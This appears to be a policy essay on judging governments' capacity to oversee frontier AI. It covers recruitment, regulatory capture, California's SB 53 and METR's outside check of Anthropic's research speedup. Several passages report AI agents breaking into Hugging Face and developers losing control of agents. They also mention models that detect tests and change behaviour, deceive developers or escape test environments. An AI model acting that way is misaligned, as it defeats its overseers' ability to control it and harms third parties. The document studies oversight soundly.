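The American power to withdraw a model deserves a high rating for speed and a low one for reliability. The federal government can apparently stop a model within hours, but its weakness is that it relies largely on developers' consent to learn whether it should. CSIS lists voluntary evaluation agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. If one of these companies ended its agreement, officials might have to choose between issuing an order based on poor information and doing nothing.

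### What remains of coercive capacity

Rich countries differ little in the coercive capacity that AI oversight needs, because any of their governments can send police to a company's head office. Force still backs the law, so a manager who deliberately breaks export controls can go to prison, and someone who defies a court order can be arrested. Governments also have emergency powers over industry. The US Defense Production Act, for example, lets the president direct private production for national defence. In February 2026, War Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Act to make the company provide its models without restrictions.

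The government had the same army and police in both of its disputes with Anthropic, so differences in raw force cannot explain why the company refused one demand and obeyed the other. In February, Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand despite his threats, and later won much of its case in California. In June, it obeyed the Commerce Department within hours. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic was legally free to reject a contract term, while ignoring the licence requirement would have exposed the company and its staff to penalties. This is only suggestive, because the demands also differed in other ways.

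Force is also more useful for stopping an activity than for learning about it. Police can seize a developer's servers, but they can't tell from the hardware whether a model will deceive its users. Officials would still need people who could test the model, and probably help from the engineers who built it. Frequent threats could make that help harder to get.

An assessor can therefore treat coercive capacity as a minimum requirement and ask only whether the state can enforce a court order against a developer on its own territory. Once it can, more soldiers or police shouldn't raise the rating. Coercive capacity deserves closer attention when the threat comes from outside the company, for example from a foreign intelligence service trying to steal a model's weights.

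## Assessing administrative capacity: expertise, continuity and independence

Legal powers are of little use unless skilled officials can advise on when to use them. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, the government's testers had little influence on the decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI (since renamed CAISSI) seems to have tested the model days earlier. But the outcome depended on a contest for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Administrative capacity therefore requires experts who stay long enough to be useful and are independent enough for their findings to affect decisions.

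### Recruitment, careers and pay

In *Bureaucracy and Growth* (1999), Peter Evans and James Rauch scored 35 developing countries on how closely their main economic agencies matched Weber's model of bureaucracy between 1970 and 1990. They asked experts on each country questions such as how many senior officials had passed an entrance examination, whether able officials could expect promotion from within, and how public pay compared with private pay. Countries with higher scores grew faster, even after allowing for their initial income and schooling.

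In a follow-up article in 2000, Rauch and Evans examined merit recruitment, pay and stable careers separately. Merit recruitment best predicted how well outside analysts rated a bureaucracy on problems such as corruption and red tape, while the effects of the other two were less clear. The data on all three came from experts describing the past, so some may have remembered the ministries of successful economies too favorably.

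Merit recruitment is fairly easy to check at an agency that oversees AI. An assessor can ask who chose the last ten technical recruits and what tasks the applicants had to complete. A good process might give candidates an unfamiliar model and a day to find out whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. Appointments that depend on a minister's recommendation would be a bad sign.

Career stability is harder to interpret. Weber's officials could spend decades applying much the same law, but someone who last trained a model in 2023 may not know how developers build models now. An overseer needs permanent staff who remember how earlier models failed and what companies promised to fix. It also needs specialists with recent experience, who may leave after two or three years. Short service is therefore a worse sign among managers and lawyers than among researchers.

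Rauch and Evans's weak result for pay probably doesn't carry over to AI, because few officials in the ministries they studied had offers like those AI developers make. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in the capital at $195,200 and says CAISI would have to pay more to attract senior researchers. The law allows higher pay for special categories of scientific and senior posts. The UK AI Security Institute adds a technical allowance to the normal civil service salary, and in 2025 it advertised research posts at up to £145,000.

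Government pays less than industry even for AI jobs that have little to do with frontier systems. When American agencies began appointing chief AI officers, who manage the government's own use of AI, Axios put the maximum federal salary at $212,100 and the median private package for the same title at around $300,000. An assessor should compare the overseer's pay with the offers its recruits turn down, including company shares, which no government can match.

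Speed of hiring matters too, because a good candidate may have another offer within a week. The US government's target is 80 days from identifying a vacancy to the new employee's first day, and in 2023 the average was about 100. An overseer that takes that long could lose its preferred candidate, and a major model could be released before the post is filled.

### Close to the industry, but separate from it

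In *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), Evans compared how Brazil, India and South Korea promoted their computer industries. He concluded that a successful state needs officials who are cohesive and loyal to their agency, and who also have dense ties to the companies they deal with. A scale of internal organisation cannot measure those ties. Korean officials came closest to meeting both conditions. Indian officials were able and had a strong professional tradition, but their distance from business left them with poor information and few partners. If officials have ties to companies but lack cohesion, individuals can end up working for whichever company knows them best.

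Evans was explaining how states build industries, a task in which officials and companies broadly want the same thing. An AI overseer, by contrast, sometimes has to tell a company to delay its best product. Close ties still help officials learn what a developer plans, but they also make it more awkward to refuse the developer, which puts more strain on the officials' autonomy.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates at the public's expense. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) attributed this mainly to the industry having a much stronger incentive to organise than the public. Capture can occur without bribery or even bad faith. If all of an agency's experts trained at the same three companies, they may share those companies' assumptions about which risks are serious.

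To check for embedded autonomy, an assessor can therefore look for regular technical contact with every frontier developer and for decisions that a developer opposed. If there is contact but no such decision, officials may be deferring to the industry, or the industry may have behaved well, so the assessor should also find out whom else the officials consult. An office that hears from academics, independent testers and people who have suffered harm is less likely to adopt the industry's view by default.

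### How an agency earns the freedom to say no

An agency with excellent staff can still be routinely overruled by its minister. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that some American agencies won freedom of action by building a reputation for doing something that nobody else could do as well. They needed that reputation among varied groups, so that a politician who overruled them would face opposition from several sides.

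Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) applies the idea to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the agency, received an application to sell the sedative thalidomide. She kept asking for better evidence of its safety, although the manufacturer pressed for approval. The drug was later found to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. The case made Kelsey famous and helped persuade Congress, in 1962, to require proof that new drugs work. Carpenter shows that the agency had built its standing before the scandal. Its pharmacologists had spent years developing demanding standards, and doctors and scientists already took them seriously.

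The FDA case is encouraging for AI evaluators, but Kelsey's questions carried weight because the company could not sell the drug without her agency's approval. CAISI and the UK institute have no such veto, so they have to rely more on their reputation. Concern for reputation can also make an agency too cautious, because the victims of a harmful product it approved are visible, whereas few people notice those who suffer because a useful product came late.

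To check an evaluator's reputation, an assessor can ask whether developers change their models after its tests, whether outside scientists use its methods, and whether politicians of more than one party defend it. An evaluator that cannot publish its work will find it difficult to gain this kind of influence and support.

Fukuyama (2013) argues that officials can have too much independence as well as too little. In his account, officials have more autonomy when politicians' instructions are less detailed. Officials who must follow a rule for everything cannot use their judgement, while those who set their own goals escape democratic control, as the armed forces of imperial Germany and Japan did with disastrous results. The best level is in between, and it rises with capacity, because skilled officials make better use of discretion. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo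 (2025) argues that AI regulators need in-house expertise and flexible tests to keep up with changes in how companies build models, but accepts that greater regulatory capacity brings risks of abuse.

For an AI overseer, the middle ground between independence and political control depends on which decisions politicians make. Elected leaders can reasonably decide which dangers an evaluator should study, how much it may spend and whether its findings justify restricting a model. If they can also change test results, the evaluator's expertise is of very little use. An assessor should find out who can alter, delay or suppress a result, and whether that person has to give reasons in writing.

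### CAISSI's record in 2026

The American evaluator's leadership was unstable before 2026. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that neither the office nor its parent agency, NIST, had a permanent leader. The office's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had just announced her departure, saying that no other group in government could match its technical skill in AI safety.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director, and then replaced him with Chris Fall. Accounts of the reversal differ. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that the administration had ousted Burns after four days, and that many people attributed this to its hostility to Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still completing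 the formalities of joining when the department selected Fall, and that a Commerce official thanked him for his willingness to serve. On either account, the department reversed an appointment it had already made on some assessment of merit. If Burns's link to Anthropic was the reason, the decision could have been a precaution against capture or a punishment for a company in dispute with the government. The department's public explanation supports neither reading.

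In June, White House officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the new executive order on AI security. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, says that testing for internal use was to continue. Some officials thought the order put a new group in charge of work that CAISI was already doing. The order made the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency responsible for a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities.

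There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, since a report that explains exactly how a model can break into a power company's computers could help attackers. That risk justifies removing dangerous details, but a general pause goes much further. Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, supported the security agencies' role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, because outside researchers and companies build on its work.

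Fall resigned in July, three months after taking over. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a Commerce official as saying the department had always meant his appointment to be temporary. This makes the resignation look less like a crisis, but it also means the department had a temporary head in charge while it withdrew two leading models. NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, became acting head as well. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but ABC News reported that the post was still vacant on 8 November, 111 days after Fall's departure was announced.

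The office still published some of its findings. Khanna's letter cites a preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which NIST posted in July. CAISI and the UK institute had found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks during their tests. Khanna's complaint was specifically that the office no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The July assessment is evidence that the staff could still do useful work quickly with a foreign partner. But it concerned a Chinese company, so it doesn't show that the office could publish an unwelcome result about an American one.

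Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that, by November, officials at the renamed CAISSI had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees or the technology industry's allies might soften its findings. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding, so the evidence is only of an opportunity to interfere. Informal reporting makes this more concerning because unwritten instructions leave no record for Congress or a court to examine.

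### Could closeness to the president help?

Others told the Associated Press that the arrangement could bring the center more prominence, and perhaps more money. The events of June give this argument some support, because staff with direct access to the White House might at least have shown their test results to the people deciding whether to withdraw Anthropic's models.

The argument about money is weaker. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). According to IFP, the president's 2027 budget request included $27 million for the office. The statement and the request both came before anyone reported the informal arrangement, so the White House could support a larger evaluator without supervising it. Congress also has to approve the money.

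A patron's support can disappear quickly. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) listed Fall among the officials with influence over AI decisions, and he resigned the following month. Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, coordinated AI policy for about eight months. When she left that job, she left what The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* called a void, which the White House had to fill. Influence that depends on a chief of staff ends when that person leaves, whereas the FDA's influence, in Carpenter's terms, came from its own reputation and survived changes of president.

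CAISSI has the beginnings of such a reputation. Budd called its experts a trusted resource for the leading AI companies, a Democrat complained when its work disappeared from view, and OpenAI asked for the office to be strengthened. Despite this support, the director's post was still vacant in November and normal publication had not resumed, so politicians can evidently still overrule the office with little political damage. OpenAI's backing is also ambiguous evidence, because a company may want a skilled evaluator to protect the public, or may prefer a voluntary evaluator to a regulator that can fine it.

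An assessor could reasonably give CAISI a fair mark for expertise and a low one for continuity and autonomy. The White House arrangement would deserve a better mark if the staff had to finalize their results in writing before sending them, and if Congress received the same version.

### Staffing in London and Brussels

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported having more than 100 technical staff, and the European AI Office reported more than 125 staff in total. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the AI Office's total includes lawyers, economists, policy specialists, administrators and staff who promote AI. IFP's review of evaluation bodies suggests that the UK institute has six to ten technical employees for each support worker. At that ratio, 100 technical staff would imply a total of about 110 to 117 people, nearly all of them working on tests and research.

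The AI Office may nonetheless be the better staffed of the two for its own task. It enforces a law, so it needs people who can draft a request for information that will survive a court challenge. The UK institute has no law to enforce, so it can assign almost everyone to research. To compare them fairly, an assessor would ask the AI Office how many of its people can test a model themselves, and ask the British government how many lawyers it would assign if Parliament gave the institute legal powers.

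CAISI is much smaller than the British and European bodies. At IFP's estimate of about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, its $10 million would pay for 28 people if it spent nothing on computing. IFP also counts a temporary loan from a government technology fund, which raises the number to about 43. IFP's estimates for the work the administration's AI plan assigns to CAISI total $52 million before computing, contracts and support staff, enough for roughly 150 people. IFP is campaigning for a larger CAISI, but 150 people is not far from the size of the British and European bodies.

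The three overseers also differ in continuity. The AI Office has hired many of its technology specialists as contract agents, who have less permanent terms than career officials. This brings in recent experience, but an assessor should check how many contracts expire in the same year. None of the three has the independence of a central bank. The UK institute is part of a government department, and the AI Office belongs to the European Commission, which also handles trade disputes with the United States. A commissioner who feared American tariffs would have a reason to delay even a well-supported case against an American developer.

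### When staff move between government and developers

Hardly anyone learns to train or test frontier models without working at or close to a developer, so an overseer that refused to hire from industry would start with a serious shortage of skill. Evans's theory also predicts some benefit from hiring from industry, since former colleagues can explain a company's habits and answer in an afternoon a question that would take a month to settle by formal letter.

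The American government has tried to make such movement easier. Under the US Tech Force, companies such as Oracle, Palantir and Meta were to lend employees to agencies temporarily and guarantee their old jobs afterwards, according to PYMNTS. That arrangement suits a project to modernise a benefits website but would work badly for AI evaluation, because a tester with a guaranteed job at a developer would be judging a past and future employer. Even if the tester showed no favouritism, rival developers might hesitate to show that person their models.

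People also move from government to industry. In July, Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley (2026), in *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government*, reported that Barbaccia, the federal government's chief information officer, was to return to the software company Palantir. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, sees a pattern in such moves. Dardari (2026), in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, argues that companies use them to win weak regulation and lucrative contracts, and Beaty (2026), in *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*, keeps a list of cases. Such a list shows that the contacts exist, but not what an official did differently in office or what would have happened if the company had hired someone else.

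Research on other regulators is mixed on whether the prospect of industry jobs makes officials more lenient. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan et al., 2015) found that lawyers at the US financial regulator who later joined firms that defend clients against it had generally pursued tougher cases, perhaps to show off their skill, although the pattern was less reassuring for lawyers based in Washington. The results may differ because a defence firm wants a formidable litigator, while a company seeking a patent benefits from a lenient examiner. An AI developer could value either quality in an evaluator.

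The closest evidence on AI officials is reassuring but limited. *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, a Brookings study of 27 former federal chief AI officers, found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers instead of redirecting them. This suggests that few used the position to switch from public service into the AI industry. But the sample is small, and an official who comes from a technology company and returns to one can have a conflict of interest without changing careers. Chief AI officers also manage their agencies' use of AI, so they have less to offer a frontier developer than an official who knows how the government tests the developer's models.

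A ban on staff moving between developers and the overseer would probably reduce the overseer's expertise more than it protected its independence. More useful rules would require recruits to sell their shares in developers, keep them away from their former employer's models for a time, and delay their return to a company they have tested. An assessor can check whether such rules exist and how often the agency waives them. The mix of former employers also matters, because ten recruits from one developer are a greater risk than ten from five developers, two universities and an independent testing group.

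### Duties that fit an existing office

Governments often give AI duties to officials who already have other jobs. When the Department of Housing and Urban Development had to name a chief AI officer, it chose its chief financial officer. This is a quick way to comply, but it doesn't add expertise. Stanford HAI (2025) examined how 266 federal agencies carried out such requirements and noted that earlier assessments had found weak and inconsistent implementation of previous federal AI directives.

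Interviews in North Carolina help explain which duties officials carry out first. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with nine members of the state's AI advisory council, five before the release of its AI roadmap in July 2026 and four afterwards, and on 49 policy documents from 19 states. North Carolina had already ordered its agencies to list the AI systems they use and to set up oversight teams. Agencies also had to notify people affected by AI, but the policy expressly created no enforceable rights. Ways to challenge or correct a decision were still only recommendations.

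Gaikwad and colleagues attribute the order partly to administrative capacity. An existing office can add an inventory to its routine reporting, while a complaints process needs new staff and legal authority. One council member said the state had paced some commitments to match its capacity because they would demand "too much effort and human capacity" from the people responsible. The roadmap gives each of its 25 recommendations an owner and a date, but says the state will have to realign its existing funding.

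Capacity is not the only explanation. The governor can order an inventory without the legislature, but only the legislature can create an enforceable right, and two relevant bills have been stuck in committee since 2025. Industry may also have played a part. One member said that the big model providers had "enormous influence", and another reported hearing more from vendors than from constituents. Gaikwad and colleagues think these causes can work together. Accounts from nine insiders on one advisory council cannot establish how much each cause contributed, especially as different people took part before and after the roadmap.

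The study concerns a state's own use of AI, but its explanation suggests that agencies overseeing frontier AI will quickly set up the parts that resemble their existing work, such as receiving forms and publishing guidance. Investigating what the forms describe will take longer. California's Office of Emergency Services already takes urgent reports at any hour, so it can readily receive a developer's incident report. It has no similar routine for judging whether the developer has correctly explained why a model escaped its test environment. For each duty, an assessor should ask who would do the work if it began next Monday and what that person would stop doing. If the work would fall to a committee or an unfilled post, the agency has little capacity to carry out the duty.

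### When headcount misleads

The number of staff is the figure that overseers publish most readily, and it can hide a great deal of lost time. Suppose that an agency has N specialist posts, that a share q of its specialists leave each year, that filling a vacancy takes h years, and that a recruit needs l years to become useful. The number of fully effective specialists is then roughly

N × [1 − q × (h + l)]

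If hiring takes four months and learning the job takes six, an agency with 100 posts and 30% annual turnover has the equivalent of about 75 fully trained specialists. An agency with 80 posts and 10% turnover has about 73. This estimate assumes that new recruits contribute nothing until they are fully trained, which understates capacity, but it also ignores the time experienced staff spend training them, which overstates it.

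Recent growth can also make a workforce fragile. In a Brookings analysis, a quarter of the federal government's AI job listings dated from 2024 or later, so many of the people hired were still on probation, and easy to remove, when the mass dismissals of early 2025 began. A headcount taken that January would not have shown this weakness. Lawfare considers whether losing cautious staff might speed up AI progress. Even if it did, that would be an argument for less oversight, and it would not help the government carry out the oversight it still promised.

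Staff on loan also inflate the figures. IFP suggests temporarily borrowing people from other agencies, but those agencies can recall them in an emergency, when the overseer needs them. The Brazilian measure by Bersch and colleagues also takes borrowed staff into account.

Headcount can understate an agency's capacity when testing is automated. Caputo recommends automated tests that an agency can easily run on each new model, which would let a small team cover more companies. People would still have to interpret the results. IFP points out that evaluators may need to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn whether it failed because it lacked an ability or because the question was faulty. IFP also assumes that a good test can last many years before it needs major changes, freeing its designers for other work. That seems optimistic for frontier AI, and an agency that planned its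 staffing this way could have plenty of people to run tests but too few to design new ones.

A staff count also doesn't show what happens to the work. An assessor can choose one important finding from the past year and trace it from the test to the decision it was meant to inform, noting how long each step took and who could have stopped it. If the finding got no further than an acting director's inbox, hiring twenty more researchers will produce more findings without removing the obstacle.

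## Assessing informational capacity: what the state can see and check for itself

An agency's experts can work only on what they can see, however skilled they are. Tax collectors faced this problem centuries ago, because they first had to find out who lived where and what each person owned.

### Making a country readable

The political scientist James Scott called the solution "legibility". In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he describes how hard it was for early modern officials to understand their own countries from the capital. People's names changed with their age or trade, villages shared out land by customs that no map recorded, and a bushel was larger in one market town than in the next. States gradually imposed permanent surnames, land registers that gave each plot an owner, and uniform measures such as the metre. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines ordered families to take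 surnames from a printed catalogue so that officials could tell them apart.

Scott also warned that the simplified picture leaves out things that matter. German foresters who valued woodland by its timber cleared the undergrowth and planted neat rows of spruce. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones did poorly because the foresters had removed much of what kept the soil fertile. A regulator that judges models by benchmark scores runs a similar risk, because developers can train a model to do well on the benchmark while behaviour that nobody measures gets worse.

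Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang (2017) found a way to measure legibility from the mistakes in a state's own census. People who have birth certificates and regular dealings with officials usually report their exact age. Elsewhere, many people or census-takers round to a number ending in 0 or 5. The Myers index measures this rounding:

M = ½ × Σ |s(d) − 10|

s(d) is the percentage of people whose reported age ends in the digit d, adjusted because the young usually outnumber the old, and the sum runs over all ten digits. If reported ages were accurate, each digit would account for about 10% of people and M would be close to 0. If 0 and 5 had 18% each and the other eight digits had 8% each, M would be 16, meaning that at least 16% of people would need a different final digit to even out the distribution. The maximum is 90.

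Lee and Zhang found that states with more accurate age data tended to collect more tax and provide more public goods. They argue that a well-informed state can stop people from using public services without paying for them. The evidence is only a correlation, and economic historians treat the same rounding of ages as a sign of poor numeracy, so the index may partly measure schooling. Still, the index is unusually useful because it tests whether the state's information is accurate, while most measures record only whether an office exists to collect it.

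Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues (2020), in *The Lay of the Land*, took the opposite approach and measured the institutions. For 85 states from 1789 onwards, they recorded whether each had a regular and reliable census, a civil register, a population register, a statistical agency and regular statistical yearbooks. They combined the five using item response theory, a technique from educational testing that treats each institution like an exam question and a state's information capacity like a pupil's ability. The "difficult" institutions help distinguish between the strongest states, and the "easy" ones between the weakest.

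Like Fukuyama, they reject measures based on results, but for a different reason: such measures can become circular. If a high vaccination rate is part of the definition of state capacity, state capacity can't explain vaccination. They therefore count resources, preferably ones that a state can transfer between policy areas and that don't depend on its current leader's preferences.

Brambor and colleagues used their index mainly to study what makes information capacity grow. Extensions of the right to vote were associated with higher capacity, but increases in political competition were not. Fiscal capacity developed differently over time, which is a good reason to assess the two separately.

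Neither measure can rank governments by their capacity to oversee AI. The United States and Britain keep no population register, so they may score below Denmark on the institutional index, but that doesn't affect whether they can examine a model. The capacity of census offices doesn't transfer to AI oversight either, because they collect data about residents, not about what developers are training.

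### What takes the place of the census

The historical tools do have counterparts for frontier AI, and an assessor can look for each of them.

| Tool for knowing a population | Counterpart for frontier AI | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Census | Register of frontier developers and large training runs | Whether it includes runs that are still under way |
| Register of births and deaths | Incident reports | How many known incidents are missing from it |
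| Land survey | Access to models before release | Whether the developer can refuse |
| Statistical agency | Staff who can test a developer's claims | Which claim they last tested and rejected |

A register should be the easiest to build, since there are so few companies to list. The EU comes closest to having one. The AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 computing operations in training, or of learning that it will. In the United States, President Biden similarly ordered companies in 2023 to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The government's ability to keep such a list had hardly changed, so the revocation is evidence about its willingness to keep one.

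Britain is strongest on access. A Foreign Office minister told MPs in a written answer of 3 December that the UK AI Security Institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). This testing is valuable, but it may come too late for some dangers, because a model can do harm while still in training, as in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

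### Being told, checking and understanding

An overseer's knowledge of a developer can reach three levels. At the first, the overseer knows only what the developer reports. At the second, it has the access and staff to check independently whether those reports are true. At the third, it understands the results well enough to work out what they imply about the model's behaviour in untested situations.

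Income tax rarely requires more than reporting by the taxpayer and checking by the state. The taxpayer files a return, an inspector compares it with bank records, and the law defines what the figures mean. The taxpayer also knows the correct figures, so the state only has to obtain them.

Even a regulator with subpoena power may be unable to find out how a frontier model will behave, because the developer may not know either. Engineers train the model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can yet reliably tell from those numbers what the model will do in a new situation. If a regulator asks whether a model would sabotage its operators, the regulator might get only test results that experts interpret differently, even if the developer is completely honest and gives full access.

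Other regulators also face this gap between checking and understanding, but it is exceptionally wide for AI. A drug company doesn't know all of a new medicine's side effects, and the FDA cannot discover them by reading the company's files. But the company and the FDA agree on randomised trials as the way to find out, and a drug doesn't act differently because it is being tested, whereas some AI models recognise tests and change their behaviour.

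Each level needs a different remedy. If a developer withholds reports, the state may need stronger legal powers. A state that gets reports but can't check them needs access and technical staff. Understanding depends on research, which a government can fund but can't guarantee will succeed by a deadline.

### California's law was built to produce evidence

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, mostly requires developers to disclose information. Large frontier developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them, and send it summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally.

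*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of the law's implementation that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment, explains why legislators might begin there. AI changes so quickly that they could entrench a bad policy by acting early or leave the public exposed by waiting. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. It relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and on government bodies to verify the companies' claims.

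The study treats several of California's early decisions as critical, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. Of these, the level of detail matters most for checking compliance. An official can ask for the result if a company promises to run a named test before each release, but can never show that the company broke a promise of "appropriate testing".

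Verification is the weaker part of SB 53, which does not require the annual independent audits that the vetoed SB 1047 would have required. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They still regard the law as a critical first step. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

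Few people can do this work, as the careers of the study's contributors show. One writer has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which should help the office interpret what it receives. Another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, its first big test, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, called narrowing the law a mistake. The likely reason for the gap is that SB 53, as passed, counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in injured nobody. Another clause covers models that deceive their developers, but only where the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, so whether it applies here is debatable.

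Even OpenAI, the company involved, wanted a stronger law, as *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in August. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI under the state's law against unfair business practices. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas largely with published material and redacted messages.

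These are one side's allegations, and no court has ruled on them. If they are accurate, California got a number from the company but not the information it would need to check that number or learn from it. The number also came from an investigation by the attorney general, while the state's reporting system for such events apparently produced nothing about the most famous one. An assessor should give SB 53 credit for creating the reporting system, then count how many of the publicly known incidents were reported through it.

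### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A nonprofit, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), carried out the most thorough outside check of a frontier developer in 2026. Anthropic let the Berkeley group, which tests frontier models, study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The speedup matters because AI that improves AI could leave overseers little time to react.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

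METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. One of its main measurements was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI itself had caused about 80% of the acceleration.

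Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could speed up other AI developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what they are missing, which is much better than a silent omission, but they still have to take the conclusion on trust.

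Two earlier episodes show how much difference a skilled check can make. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less certain, giving a central estimate just below 2 but calling a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

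The public statement was defensible, but an official who saw only that version would have misjudged the margin, which mattered because the company's early-warning threshold was a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

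METR could check far more than any reader of its report, but it still had trouble interpreting the evidence. It reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to put it together. The published numbers are also hard to interpret. When METR included models from all developers in the index, the acceleration fell to 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tuned its models less to benchmarks than its competitors did.

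The most important lesson for a government is that this check was cheap. It took two and a half people eleven weeks, or a little over half a working year for one person. At a full cost of $500,000 a year per specialist, the labour would cost less than $300,000. Even CAISSI could afford that, but permission to enter the building and read the files is much harder to get than the money.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report and requested the full version. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that it could not provide the full report or the omitted information. White accepted that this made it hard for others to verify METR's work and called it a trade-off that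 Anthropic was still assessing.

Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, answered the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted the case for not publishing trade secrets but argued that Anthropic could still show them to a committee in confidence. His position is stronger in principle, because Anthropic's stated worry is about rival developers, and a committee that kept the material secret would not help them. The company could reply that committees sometimes leak and that a leak could accelerate the whole industry. A government evaluator with secure premises would be a safer recipient, and could tell the committee whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusion.

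METR gives technical assistance to the European AI Office and works with the UK AI Security Institute. An assessor should count such help as part of a state's informational capacity if the state can rely on it in a dispute. In this case, a state could not rely on it, because METR's access came from an agreement with Anthropic and METR had no right to pass the evidence to anyone else.

### Who knew about the attack on Hugging Face

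OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI was slow to discover that it was responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the sequence from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an attack by autonomous AI agents. OpenAI contacted the platform to ask about the effects, apparently unaware of its own role. On 19 July, OpenAI identified an attack by agents on its internal systems. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials found in the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them, and OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

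The first outside account of how the agents had behaved, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, produced it. They had six days on site at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

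| Date in 2026 | Who learned | What they learned | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
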